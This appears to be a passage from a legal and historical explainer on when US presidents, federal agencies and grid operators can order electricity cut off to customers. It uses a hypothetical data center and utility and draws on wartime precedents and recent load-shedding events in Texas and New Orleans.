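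A solar storm can meet the definition without any malicious act. Solar storms induce currents in long transmission lines, which can overheat transformers and destabilize voltage. In March 1989 a storm collapsed Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left about six million people without power. However, the definition requires disruption of "electronic devices or communications networks", and a large transformer is mostly copper, steel and oil. If a storm damaged only transformers, the government would have to argue that they count as "hardware" under the definition, or that the storm had disrupted the electronic equipment that protects them. The 1989 storm would probably have met the definition, because protective devices tripped and set off the collapse.

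The geomagnetic storm also has to be severe enough. The strongest in two decades reached the Earth in May 2024 and caused no serious problems for the North American grid. Forecasters may see an eruption on the sun a day or more before it reaches the Earth, but they often cannot tell how severe its effects will be until it passes monitoring satellites, less than an hour before it arrives, so a President who wanted to order precautionary shutdowns would need to have the paperwork ready in advance.

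A cyberattack that does not threaten the grid is not a grid security emergency, however much harm it does. Ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days in May 2021, and drivers in the Southeast ran short of gasoline. The electricity supply was not in danger, so section 215A would not have applied. It also would not apply if criminals took over the computers at Ridge Road and used them to attack banks. Cutting the power might end the attack, but the devices involved are not essential to the grid. If the intruders could also make the site's demand swing by several hundred megawatts, they might destabilize the grid, and the President would have a much better case for declaring a grid security emergency.

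### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defense needs ahead of other business. Under Title I, the President can require companies to accept federal contracts and give them priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding how much of a scarce supply goes to each use. The Act defines "national defense" broadly, to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. A 2012 executive order delegated the powers over energy, including electricity, to the Secretary of Energy.

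The best-known use in an energy crisis was to require companies to supply gas. In January 2001, gas companies feared that Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility close to bankruptcy, would not pay them. President Clinton ordered them to keep delivering, and President Bush briefly extended the order.

A priority order could indirectly leave a customer without power. If an army base places a priority order for 40 megawatts on an evening when Marlow Electric is short of power, the company must serve the base first and may have to disconnect another customer. But the order would not require the company to disconnect Ridge Road in particular.

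An allocation order could come closer to a shutdown order. The Department's regulations allow a directive that prohibits the use of selected materials, services or facilities, or diverts them from one purpose to another. Read literally, this could include an order to stop supplying electricity for a particular use. Agencies have rarely allocated anything since the Cold War, although the Federal Emergency Management Agency did so in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country.

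For electricity, the Act itself is a serious obstacle. Congress designated energy as a strategic and critical material subject to Title I (Congressional Research Service, 2025). But under section 106, that designation gives the President no new authority for the mandatory allocation of fuels, "electricity or any other form of energy". The government could answer that it had authority before the designation, because electricity was already a "material" or a "service". The text permits that argument, but to accept it, a court would have to find a rationing power that Congress took care not to create in 1980. The President would also have to make special findings of scarcity and hardship before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the market.

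The original Act included a power to requisition property, which might have let the government take over a utility's equipment and operate the switches itself. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a federal spending watchdog. Much recent use of the Act has been financial. In October 2026 the President invoked it to authorize purchases and financial support for domestic petroleum, according to Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026).

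Most of the Act is temporary. Congress had extended those provisions to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A further extension, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026. Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* reports that the President signed this extension on September 2.

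Federal agencies run out of funding on the same day. In late November congressional leaders still had to choose between finishing the year's spending bills and passing another stopgap, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Either could include another extension of the Act, but an official who plans to use the Act after December 11 should first check that it is still in force. The Act lapsed as recently as October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The provision that protects companies from damages for complying with an order under the Act is permanent.

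### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most US economic sanctions. It lets the President regulate, compel or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come entirely or in substantial part from outside the United States.

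This power could apply to an electricity customer. If a foreign company owned the Ridge Road data center, the data center's contract with Marlow Electric would involve foreign property, and the President could prohibit Marlow Electric from supplying it. Sanctions routinely have a similar effect, because US companies usually cannot legally provide goods or services to a business whose property the government has blocked. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. IEEPA protects a company that complies in good faith, so Marlow Electric would face less legal risk than if it followed an order from the governor.

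IEEPA does not apply if Americans own the site and no foreigner has an interest in it. Courts have read "any interest" broadly, so a foreign tenant with servers in the building might be enough to cover dealings with that tenant. One tenant's interest would less clearly justify cutting off the whole building. IEEPA also requires a foreign threat in addition to a foreign interest, and a dangerous domestic project does not become a foreign threat just because a Canadian pension fund owns part of the building.

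President Trump applied IEEPA to the grid in Executive Order 13920 of May 2020, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in the bulk-power system. The order prohibited buying or installing certain grid equipment in which foreigners had an interest, if the Secretary of Energy found that a foreign adversary was connected with the equipment and that it posed an undue risk. It also directed the Secretary to recommend ways to isolate or replace risky equipment already in place. This provision came closest to a shutdown power, because isolating a transformer means de-energizing it. President Biden suspended the order for 90 days in January 2021, and the declared emergency lapsed that May.

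In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" importation, and the Court did not read that word to include a power to tax. An order to stop supplying a foreign-owned site is easier to defend, because IEEPA expressly allows the President to "prohibit" transactions. The ruling is a bigger problem for an order that uses foreign ownership as the basis for a larger program, such as federal control over which data centers may run, because a court would want clearer words than "regulate" to authorize it.

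### The 2025 energy emergency

On January 20, 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156. He acted under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which sets out how a President declares an emergency but gives no powers to deal with it. The President must name the other statutes the government will use. The emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it. Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In February 2025, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against a resolution to end the energy emergency.

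The order directed agencies to use their emergency powers to increase the production, transport and generation of energy, under a definition of energy that excluded wind and sunlight. According to the National Law Review, the later Executive Order 14262, on keeping power plants open, presented its policy partly as a response to that emergency.

The declaration adds very little authority to cut off power. It does not trigger section 215A because it is not a finding that someone has attacked the grid. It mentions hostile foreign actors, but the President did not invoke IEEPA. Its purpose is to increase energy production, so an official who cited it to disconnect a customer would have to explain how disconnection served that purpose.

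### Fuel and nuclear licenses

Section 404 of the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978 (42 U.S.C. 8374) dates from a time when the government worried about running out of oil and gas. It lets the President prohibit any electric power plant from using natural gas or petroleum as its primary fuel if the President declares a "severe energy supply interruption". The interruption must be a national shortage of significant scope and duration that threatens major harm to safety or the economy, and it must result from a loss of petroleum supplies, sabotage, terrorism or an act of God. The President can also direct coal to particular plants during certain fuel shortages.

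The prohibition is one of the few federal powers that expressly lets the President stop generation. A plant that can burn only gas would have to shut down. But the purpose is to save fuel, and an order lasts no longer than the interruption or 90 days, whichever is shorter, unless the President extends it and sends the extension to Congress. The President cannot delegate the power. Gas fuels about 40 percent of US electricity generation, so a broad prohibition today could itself cause blackouts. The power is also poorly suited to stopping one customer, because shutting a gas plant takes supply from the whole grid. The Act defines a power plant as one that produces electricity for sale or exchange, so gas turbines that a data center runs only for itself are outside the definition, although a separate category of large fuel-burning installations may cover some of them.

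The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not the President, has the power to order a nuclear plant to shut down. The Commission licenses the plants and can suspend a license immediately when public health or safety requires it. In March 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. A licensee can ask for a hearing but must comply with the order in the meantime.

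Section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act gives the Commission a wider emergency power. If Congress declares a war or national emergency, the Commission can suspend licenses or order a plant to operate when it considers this necessary for the common defense and security. A declaration by the President alone is not enough.

An order to shut down a nuclear plant usually leaves every customer connected, though a data center that draws its power directly from the reactor might be an exception. Cutting the plant's lines to the grid would be a bad way to shut it down, because a reactor still needs power for cooling after it stops and would have to rely on its emergency generators.

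### An order with no statute behind it

A President might order a shutdown anyway and rely on the Constitution. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that an imminent steelworkers' strike would cause a shortage of weapons, so he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power five years earlier. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3. Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the President's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

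Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which divides presidential action into three categories:

| What Congress has done | The President's authority | An order to Marlow Electric |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | The grid is under attack, and the Secretary orders a disconnection under section 215A after the President's directive |
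| Neither authorized nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | A sudden danger that no statute addresses |
| Expressed or implied a contrary wish | At its "lowest ebb" | The President orders a disconnection that the existing statutes exclude |

Suppose Ridge Road is American-owned, the grid is healthy and power is plentiful. The President believes the data center's activity threatens national security and signs an order requiring Marlow Electric to disconnect it. The President's lawyers would try to keep the case in the zone of twilight. No statute forbids the President to order a disconnection, and Congress may never have considered this danger. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of legal claims against Iran although no statute specifically authorized it. The Court relied partly on related statutes and on a long history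 of Congress accepting similar settlements. The lawyers could also cite the President's recognized power to repel a sudden attack.

Marlow Electric would argue that Congress has regulated this field closely. The Federal Power Act leaves retail service to the states unless it provides otherwise. Section 215A allows emergency measures only to protect the grid, and only for 15 days at a time. IEEPA requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest. These limits would be pointless if a President could avoid them all by issuing a different kind of order. Presidents also have no long history of cutting off individual customers that Congress could be said to have accepted. On these facts Marlow Electric has the better argument, and a court would probably put the order in the weakest category.

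The President would have a stronger case for acting without a statute during an actual attack on the country that left no time to use one. But section 215A requires only a written directive from the President and an order from the Secretary, which can take minutes, so lack of time is a weak justification for bypassing it if the attack threatens the grid. The justification is stronger if no statute covers the danger.

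A shutdown order might also achieve its purpose before a court rules it unlawful, because a shutdown can do so in an evening. A federal judge blocked Truman's steel seizure three weeks after it began, but the government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled on June 2, almost two months after his order.

Marlow Electric would have to decide sooner than that. Section 215A, the Defense Production Act and IEEPA protect companies that comply with orders issued under them, but those protections would not cover an order based on the Constitution alone. No statute would set a penalty for refusing. The government would have to ask a court to compel the company, and the company's lawyers might well prefer that, because a judge's order would give it a much better defense if Ridge Road later sued.

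## Federal control of electricity in the world wars and the Cold War

In 1918 a federal official closed most factories east of the Mississippi to save coal. In 1945 a federal agency could order a utility to disconnect a shop for lighting its window. The wartime statutes that granted these powers have expired, and no law in force today so clearly lets a federal official forbid a customer to use electricity. Section 202(c) is also part of this history, but in wartime it was used mostly to connect utilities to one another.

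### Shortages in the First World War

By 1915, war orders from Britain, France and Russia had used up all the spare electricity around Niagara Falls and Buffalo. Pittsburgh also ran short, and Klass and Owen describe rolling blackouts in the region's industrial cities. Utilities mostly served their own areas and had few lines to their neighbors, so some had idle plants while others ran out of power.

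No statute specifically gave the federal government control of electricity, so officials relied on their powers to obtain what the military needed. In December 1917 the Secretary of War requisitioned the entire output of a hydroelectric company at Niagara Falls for war production. The company then needed all the water in its canal, which also supplied a mill run by the International Paper Company. Nobody ordered the mill to close, but losing its water for most of 1918 had the same effect. The Supreme Court later held that the government had to pay International Paper for the loss.

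The War Industries Board, which coordinated military purchasing, ranked industries on preference lists for coal, transport and electric power. It also asked Congress to let the President take central control of existing electric systems and develop new generating capacity, but Congress did not pass the bill.

### The factory closures of January 1918

Harry Garfield, the Fuel Administrator, issued the broadest order of the war. President Wilson had appointed Garfield, a college president, under the Food and Fuel Control Act of August 1917, usually called the Lever Act, which provided for government control of food and fuel during the war. By January 1918, congestion on the eastern railroads was keeping coal from cities and ports. Garfield signed the order on January 17, and it took effect the next morning.

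The Omaha Daily Bee's *Fuel Conservation Order in Effect Despite Request of U.S. Senate for Delay* (1918) printed the text of the federal order. For five days, and then on every Monday from January 28 to March 25, no manufacturer could "burn fuel or use power derived from fuel for any purpose". This covered electricity from a coal-fired utility as well as a factory's own boilers, but not mills that ran on water power. The order applied throughout the United States east of the Mississippi and in all of Louisiana and Minnesota.

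The ban applied to factories and did not require electric companies to disconnect anyone. Garfield combined it with an order requiring coal dealers to supply railroads, homes, hospitals, public utilities and certain other users first. During the five days, state fuel administrators could also divert incoming rail shipments of coal to those users.

The exceptions took up much of the order:

- Plants that had to run continuously could use enough fuel to avoid serious damage to the plant or its contents.
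- Makers of perishable food could carry on, and makers of other food could apply for permission.
- Daily newspapers could print as usual during the five days, but on Mondays could produce only a holiday edition.
- War industries on a separate list could stay open.

On Mondays the order also prohibited heating most offices, shops and theaters. Food shops could keep their heat on until noon and drugstores all day. Streetcars and subways could use no more fuel for power than on the previous Sunday.

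Garfield relied on the penalties in the Lever Act, and the Justice Department announced that US attorneys would act against manufacturers and coal dealers who refused to comply. Companies had trouble finding out how to comply. The Houston Post (1918) reported that the Fuel Administration received so many telegrams requesting rulings that it gave the list of exempt industries to the press.

Pennsylvania's labor department estimated that the five-day closure would put about two million people in the state out of work. Congress received many protests, and the Senate voted to ask Garfield for a delay at about the time he made the order public. The Senate's request had no legal force, and the closures went ahead. Some members considered changing the part of the Lever Act that Garfield had used, but a bill could hardly have passed both houses in time, according to the Winston-Salem Journal (1918).

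Wilson publicly supported the order, and some of the businesses it closed did too, at least through their associations. *Pledges to Cooperate with Fuel Administrator* (1918) reproduces a resolution endorsing the order from a New York league of more than a thousand manufacturers and dealers.

On January 19, a railroad official reported better coal deliveries to New York, but it was too early to tell much about the effect of the closures. In February, Garfield canceled the remaining Monday closures, and the Fuel Administration ceased operations in 1919.

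### The wartime origin of section 202(c)

In 1919 the Secretary of War asked Colonel Charles Keller to find out why war factories had run short of electricity. Keller concluded that the country needed more lines between regions. According to Klass and Owen, Congress had his findings in mind when it wrote section 202(c) in 1935. The Senate committee called the section a temporary power meant to "avoid a repetition of the conditions during the last war". Its origin in wartime shortages helps explain why the section does not mention disconnection.

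The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, originally held the emergency authority under section 202(c). The best-documented use of it was in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war. Demand from defense factories had exceeded supply in the Southeast, which depended heavily on hydroelectric dams. The Commission declared an emergency and issued ten orders the same day. One required a new 100,000-volt circuit between a Duke Power substation and one belonging to the Carolina Aluminum Company. Another required a 110,000-volt line between the utilities serving New Orleans and Mississippi.

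The Commission also wanted customers to use less electricity. It had just used section 202(c) to order companies to build lines, but to reduce consumption it issued a "Recommendation for Curtailment". Time reported that the Commission was working out a rationing system with a large utility group, that Atlanta had stopped night baseball, and that many towns had dimmed their streets.

The officials who first used section 202(c) during a real shortage issued orders about supply but only recommended that customers use less power. This gives some support to the view that the section does not authorize orders to stop using power. It doesn't prove that the officials thought they lacked that authority, because they may simply have expected customers to cooperate.

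The 1941 orders also bear on whether the Secretary can give orders to a city utility. One of them named the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency that section 201 exempts in the same terms as city and state utilities. That order is a useful precedent for the Department of Energy, but a weak one, because a federal agency had little reason to resist.

After Pearl Harbor, the Commission no longer had to determine that a shortage existed before using its emergency powers. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Date in Infamy and PUF* reports that the trade press told utilities the declaration of war had activated these powers automatically. The Commission used its section 202(c) authority 22 times during the war and also helped private utilities form power pools to share generation across a region.

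### The War Production Board and the brownout

A different agency, acting under a different statute, imposed restrictions on customers. Under a 1940 defense law that Congress widened in 1942, the President could allocate any material or facility that defense needs had made scarce. The President delegated this authority to the War Production Board, whose Office of War Utilities dealt with electricity, gas and water.

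Many of the War Production Board's early restrictions were meant to save metal. Its Utilities Order U-1 limited the lines a utility could build to reach new customers. Customers might have avoided the limits by building lines themselves, so the Board also prohibited utilities from connecting to a customer's line that exceeded the limits, unless it gave specific permission. A version of the order for farms allowed small connections if a county war board certified that electricity would substantially increase production or save labor. These rules bound utilities and affected people who wanted service, but they did not restrict how existing customers used power.

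Coal was short again in January 1945, and on the 15th the War Production Board ordered a brownout through Utilities Order U-9 (Federal Register, 1945). From February 1, the order banned the use of electricity for outdoor advertising, decorative lighting and most signs. Shop windows had to go dark unless the light was necessary to see inside. Theaters could keep 60 watts on each marquee, and doctors and hotels could use the same amount to light a sign. The order also covered government bodies, so cities had to turn off ornamental street lighting that public safety did not require.

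A utility could ask for its whole area to be exempt if compliance would save no coal or other scarce fuel, which would have helped places that ran on hydropower. A customer could appeal on grounds of exceptional hardship or danger to public health or safety.

The Board made utilities responsible for much of the enforcement:

1. The utility had to tell its customers about the ban.
2. If it knew that a customer was breaking the rules, it had to inform the customer.
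3. If the customer continued, it had to send a written warning and mail a copy to the Board's district office.
4. The Board could then direct the utility to disconnect the customer and set the conditions for reconnection.

Willful violation was also a crime. The order did not require a hearing before disconnection.

The fourth step is the closest wartime precedent for an order against a single site such as the Ridge Road data center. A federal agency could cut off one retail customer because of how that customer used electricity, even when the grid had plenty of generating capacity. But the Board banned those uses only to save scarce fuel, so the order would not have supported disconnecting a business whose work was dangerous for some other reason.

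The Board revoked the brownout on May 8, 1945, the day the war in Europe ended. Officials had aimed to save two million tons of coal a year. The head of the Office of War Utilities said the brownout had saved 500,000 tons in three months, according to a United Press story reposted in *America at war! (1941–)*. That would match the target rate, but the figure came from the office that ran the program. Some people in private industry had expected much smaller savings, according to an account from the La Crosse Public Library.

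### Seizing a utility

President Roosevelt could also place electric utilities under government control. On January 12, 1945, during a labor dispute, he authorized the Secretary of War to take over the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company. Executive Order 9511, published in the Federal Register (1945), cited the Constitution and section 9 of the 1940 draft law. Congress had amended that section in 1943 to cover strikes at plants the war effort needed.

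The Secretary could run the company "in such manner as he deems necessary for the successful prosecution of the War". Read literally, those words would have let him cut off a customer, although the seizure was meant to keep power flowing. He had to return the property within 60 days of deciding that the war effort no longer required it.

### Planning for power after a nuclear attack

The Defense Production Act revived many of these controls for the Korean War. Bell's *Defense Production Act 1950 2020* notes that the Act needed annual renewal. In December 1950 the Interior Department used the Act to set up an agency for electricity, which it soon renamed the Defense Electric Power Administration. The agency had "defense control and expansion functions over the power industry", according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. The department closed it in June 1953.

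The legal authority remained after the agency ended. The version of Executive Order 10480 (August 1953) in the National Archives' *Executive Orders* assigned the Act's priority and allocation functions for electric power to the Secretary of the Interior. After a nuclear attack, the Secretary could have used them to tell surviving utilities which customers to supply first. A willful violation carried a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Such an allocation would mainly have redirected supply, but customers low on the list might have received no power.

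Interior later revived the Defense Electric Power Administration as a standby organization that would bring in utility executives during an emergency. Executive Order 11490 (1969) required the Federal Power Commission to help Interior prepare national emergency plans for electric power, under a 1962 agreement between the two agencies.

When Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977, the department took over this work and called its standby body the Emergency Electric Power Administration. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) later examined how this body would handle war, sabotage or terrorism. GAO's *Federal Electrical Emergency Preparedness Is Inadequate* (1981) found that the body's representatives were unsure of their authority and doubted that it could operate in an emergency. The government might therefore have struggled to allocate power after an attack,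 even if the law allowed it to.

### Which powers remain

Most of the powers to restrict customers have gone, and the powers over supply have lasted better.

| Instrument | Status today |
|---|---|
| Lever Act bans on using fuel and power | Lapsed after the First World War |
| Section 202(c) orders | In force; the Secretary of Energy has held the power since 1977 |
| War Production Board limits on connections and use | Lapsed after the Second World War |
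| Seizure of a utility under the 1940 draft law | Lapsed in 1947; a 1948 law allows seizure of plants that refuse certain military orders |
| Allocation under the Defense Production Act | Temporary, and subject to the Act's restriction on rationing energy |

The Cold War delegation bears on whether the President could ration electricity under the Act before Congress added that restriction in 1980. Executive Order 10480 supports the government's case because as early as 1953 it treated electric power as something the President could allocate. But the order shows only what the executive branch believed, and a court would decide for itself what Congress meant in 1950.

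A new declaration of war would activate the war clause of section 202(c) at once, as the 1941 declaration did, but it would not restore the authority behind Garfield's closures or the brownout. Prohibiting particular uses of electricity across the country would probably require a new act of Congress.

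## How US grid operators order and carry out load shedding

Grid operators can order utilities to disconnect customers without a government order or a regulator's prior approval, but only to protect the grid itself. They act under NERC's reliability standards, which federal law makes binding on the companies that run the grid. An operator can give the order by phone, and a single order can cut power to a hundred thousand homes.

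### Where operators get the authority

The standards used to be voluntary. In August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across the Northeast and into Canada, cutting power to about 50 million people. A joint US-Canadian investigation found that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron in time could have stopped the spread. In 2005 Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. According to FERC's *Transmission Operations Reliability Standards*, the section requires a FERC-certified organization to develop "mandatory and enforceable" standards. NERC says FERC certified it for this work on July 20, 2006.

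Section 215 covers every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system in the 48 contiguous states. That includes city utilities and the main Texas grid, which are outside much of the rest of the Act. The standards give each company duties according to its role:

- The reliability coordinator watches the grid across a wide area and has the highest authority over its operation.
- The balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal in its area.
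- The transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in its area.
- The distribution provider, usually the distribution utility, runs the local feeders.

One organization often has several roles. In southern Louisiana, for example, MISO is both reliability coordinator and balancing authority. A transmission operator can also shed load on its own initiative, and MISO's emergency procedure expressly preserves that authority.

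The standards do not bind ordinary customers. A utility's right to cut off a household normally comes from its tariff, which lets it interrupt service when the grid is in danger.

### The three alert levels

When a region runs short of power, the reliability coordinator declares an energy emergency alert. NERC's emergency operations standard, *EOP-011-4* (2026), defines the alert levels.

| Level | Situation | Usual response |
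|---|---|---|
| 1 | All available generation is in use or committed, and the balancing authority is worried about its reserves | Stop sales to other systems that it is free to interrupt |
| 2 | The balancing authority cannot meet expected demand by normal means but still has its minimum reserves | Ask the public to save power, lower the voltage slightly, and call on customers who have agreed to cut their use |
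| 3 | The balancing authority cannot maintain its minimum reserves, and load shedding is imminent or under way | Disconnect customers who have not agreed to interruptions |

An operator is not legally required to go through the levels in order. The sudden failure of a large power plant can take a region straight to level 3. The alerts also cover only supply shortages. If a transmission line is about to overload, the operator may have to shed load nearby even though power is plentiful elsewhere, and it can do so with no alert in force.

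### The instruction and the duty to obey

An order to shed load usually moves down the chain like this:

1. The reliability coordinator or balancing authority works out how many megawatts have to come off, and where.
2. It phones the transmission operators. Each one repeats the instruction, and the caller confirms it.
3. The transmission operators divide the megawatts among the utilities in their areas, often by each utility's share of peak demand.
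4. Each distribution utility chooses feeders and opens their breakers.
5. The utility rotates the outage among feeders until the coordinator allows it to restore everyone.

NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017) requires transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers to comply with the reliability coordinator's instructions. A company may refuse only if it physically cannot carry out an instruction, for example because a breaker is jammed, or if doing so "would violate safety, equipment, regulatory, or statutory requirements", for example by putting a repair crew in danger. The company must tell the coordinator as soon as it realizes that it cannot comply.

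A utility may not refuse an instruction because it disagrees about whether the grid is in danger, but it may question the instruction. The *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) from Entergy, a utility group that serves much of Louisiana, cites the standard's drafters, who explained that nothing prevents a company from asking questions once it has repeated the instruction back. But Entergy was unsure enough about this to ask its regional reliability body for guidance.

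NERC gives its worst violation grade, "severe," both to disobeying an order and to a company's failure to report that it can't comply. Control rooms record their calls and keep logs, so investigators can usually reconstruct who ordered what.

NERC or one of its regional entities can fine a company after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and FERC can review the fine. The maximum is the same as for violating a 202(c) order, now about $1.6 million a day for each violation. The amount depends on how serious the violation was and what the company did to fix it. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout. Federal power agencies must also follow the standards, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that they do not have to pay fines for violating them.

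### Automatic shedding and protected feeders

Manual shedding takes minutes, which is too slow if several power plants fail at once. Utilities therefore also use underfrequency load shedding, in which they equip some feeders with relays that measure the grid's frequency and open the breakers within a fraction of a second if it falls too far. Engineers choose the feeders and settings in advance under a separate NERC standard, so nobody gives an instruction at the time. In Texas in 2021, the relays were set to disconnect 5 percent of load at 59.3 cycles a second and a further 10 percent at each of two lower frequencies.

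Operators try not to use feeders with automatic underfrequency relays for manual shedding, because a relay can't shed load from a feeder that is already off when the frequency plunges. EOP-011-4 requires transmission operators to minimize the overlap between the feeders they plan to use for manual shedding and those set up for automatic shedding. They must also minimize the use of feeders that serve sites essential to the grid's reliability, including critical gas facilities. Many gas wells, processing plants and pipeline compressors run on electricity, so cutting their power can deprive power plants of fuel and make the shortage worse.

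Hospitals are not essential to the grid in this sense, so their protection from load shedding comes mainly from state rules and utilities' own plans. Entergy, for example, ranks every feeder each year by how important its customers are to public safety and sheds the most critical feeders last.

Utilities usually exempt a whole feeder from load shedding, so customers on the same feeder as a hospital keep their power too. In February 2021, office towers in downtown Austin stayed lit while nearby homes lost power, partly because the towers shared circuits with critical buildings.

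### Dividing 3,000 megawatts

Suppose a grid operator needs to shed 3,000 megawatts across four utilities with a combined peak demand of 40,000 megawatts. It divides the total by each utility's share of that peak:

| Utility | Peak demand (MW) | Share | Must shed (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Power | 20,000 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Bay Electric | 12,000 | 30% | 900 |
| Hill Valley Power | 7,600 | 19% | 570 |
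| Marlow Electric | 400 | 1% | 30 |

Marlow Electric's customers are drawing 360 megawatts. The Ridge Road data center takes 60 through its own substation, and the other 300 go out on 50 feeders at about 6 megawatts each. Twenty feeders serve hospitals, waterworks and other critical sites, and another 15 have underfrequency relays, which leaves 15 for rotating outages.

To shed 30 megawatts, Marlow Electric has to keep five feeders off at all times. It divides the 15 feeders into three groups and switches groups every 30 minutes, so each group is off for half an hour and then on for an hour. At each switch, it opens the next five breakers just before closing the previous five. It may need to shed slightly more than 30 megawatts, because a feeder draws extra power when it comes back on and all its air conditioners start together.

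Ridge Road's demand increases the amount that Marlow Electric has to shed, but the data center is not on any of the 15 feeders. It keeps its power unless its contract or a special rule for large loads makes it subject to shedding.

Rotating the outages works only while the shortage stays fairly small. If the operator needed 9,000 megawatts, a quarter of what the region is drawing, Marlow Electric's share would be 90 megawatts. All 15 feeders would have to stay off, and their customers would get no power until the emergency eased or the utility began shutting off protected feeders too.

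### Texas, February 2021

Severe cold in February 2021 froze equipment at power plants and reduced the natural gas supply. ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation unavailable for more than two days, according to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). That was nearly half of the state's record winter demand.

On February 15, ERCOT went from the first alert level to the third in just over an hour. Rotating outages began at 1:25 a.m. and at first reached about 10,500 megawatts, according to ERCOT's announcement, reproduced in Secure the Grid's *Federal Complaint Filed on Texas Grid Collapse*. ERCOT instructed transmission operators to shed load, and each had a fixed share of the total. Oncor, the utility for Dallas and Fort Worth, had to shed more than a third.

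The frequency kept falling while utilities opened breakers. It fell to 59.302 cycles a second, barely above the level that triggers the first automatic relays, and stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. After nine minutes below 59.4, more power plants could have disconnected to protect their equipment, and the whole grid might have collapsed.

The shortage grew during the day. FERC and NERC give these figures for the three grid operators that shed load that week:

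| Grid operator | Most load shed at once (MW) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 20,000 | Nearly three days |
| Southwest Power Pool | 2,718 | Over four hours in total |
| MISO, in its southern region | 700 | Over two hours |

The outages that grid operators ordered during the February 2021 winter storm were together the largest deliberate load shedding in US history. Most of the harm was in Texas, where more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Load shedding did not cause all of this harm, because some outages came from storm damage to power lines. Many people later sued, mainly over who should pay for the harm.

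The outages lasted so long partly because utilities ran out of feeders to rotate. ERCOT needed to shed about a quarter of what Texans would otherwise have used. Once a utility had set aside its critical feeders and those with automatic relays, it often had to disconnect all the rest to meet its share, so it could not restore power to some customers by cutting off others.

Utilities also cut power to some gas facilities that supplied power plants. Most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were not protected from manual load shedding, often because nobody had told the utility they were critical. Power outages caused 21.5 percent of the fall in gas production, while frozen equipment and wells that companies closed to prevent freezing together caused about 43 percent.

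That 21.5 percent also includes outages from storm-damaged lines, so it is hard to say how much was due to load shedding. Outages already accounted for 18 percent of the fall on the February 14 gas day, which ran into the next morning and included only the first hours of load shedding. Load shedding therefore probably wasn't the main cause of the gas shortage, but it did make the shortage worse. FERC and NERC recommended that the standards protect critical gas facilities, which led to the gas provisions now in EOP-011-4.

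### New Orleans, May 2025

On May 25, 2025, MISO ordered load shedding around New Orleans because transmission lines could not bring in enough power. Four generating units were out for planned maintenance and eight had failed, according to MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025). A tornado in March had also damaged one of the four major lines into the area.

MISO's models showed that losing a second major line would badly overload a third. In such cases MISO tries to determine within 15 minutes whether the failure could spread. If it cannot finish the study in time, it assumes the failure could spread. MISO told Louisiana's regulator that its study had found a risk of cascading blackouts, but Entergy understood that the study had failed to reach a solution. Under MISO's procedure, either result justified declaring an emergency.

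Entergy expected to avoid shedding load. It had proposed rerouting power through different lines, and MISO had approved the plan, saying at 12:56 p.m. that it would remove the problem entirely. This is Entergy's timeline of what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:59 p.m. | MISO declares a transmission emergency but asks for no action |
| 4:20 p.m. | MISO tells Entergy to shed 500 megawatts "in the Slidell and New Orleans areas" |
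| 4:25 p.m. | Entergy asks about rerouting and learns that it will not work |
| 4:33 p.m. | Entergy starts shedding load |
| 4:39 p.m. | Distribution staff have shed 75 megawatts, and transmission staff take over |
| 4:53 p.m. | The overload risk falls below MISO's threshold |
| 5:50 p.m. | MISO begins to allow restoration |
| 10:41 p.m. | All of Entergy's customers have power again |

MISO ordered a second utility, Cleco, to shed 100 megawatts at 4:30. Altogether, about 100,000 customers lost power, according to Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025).

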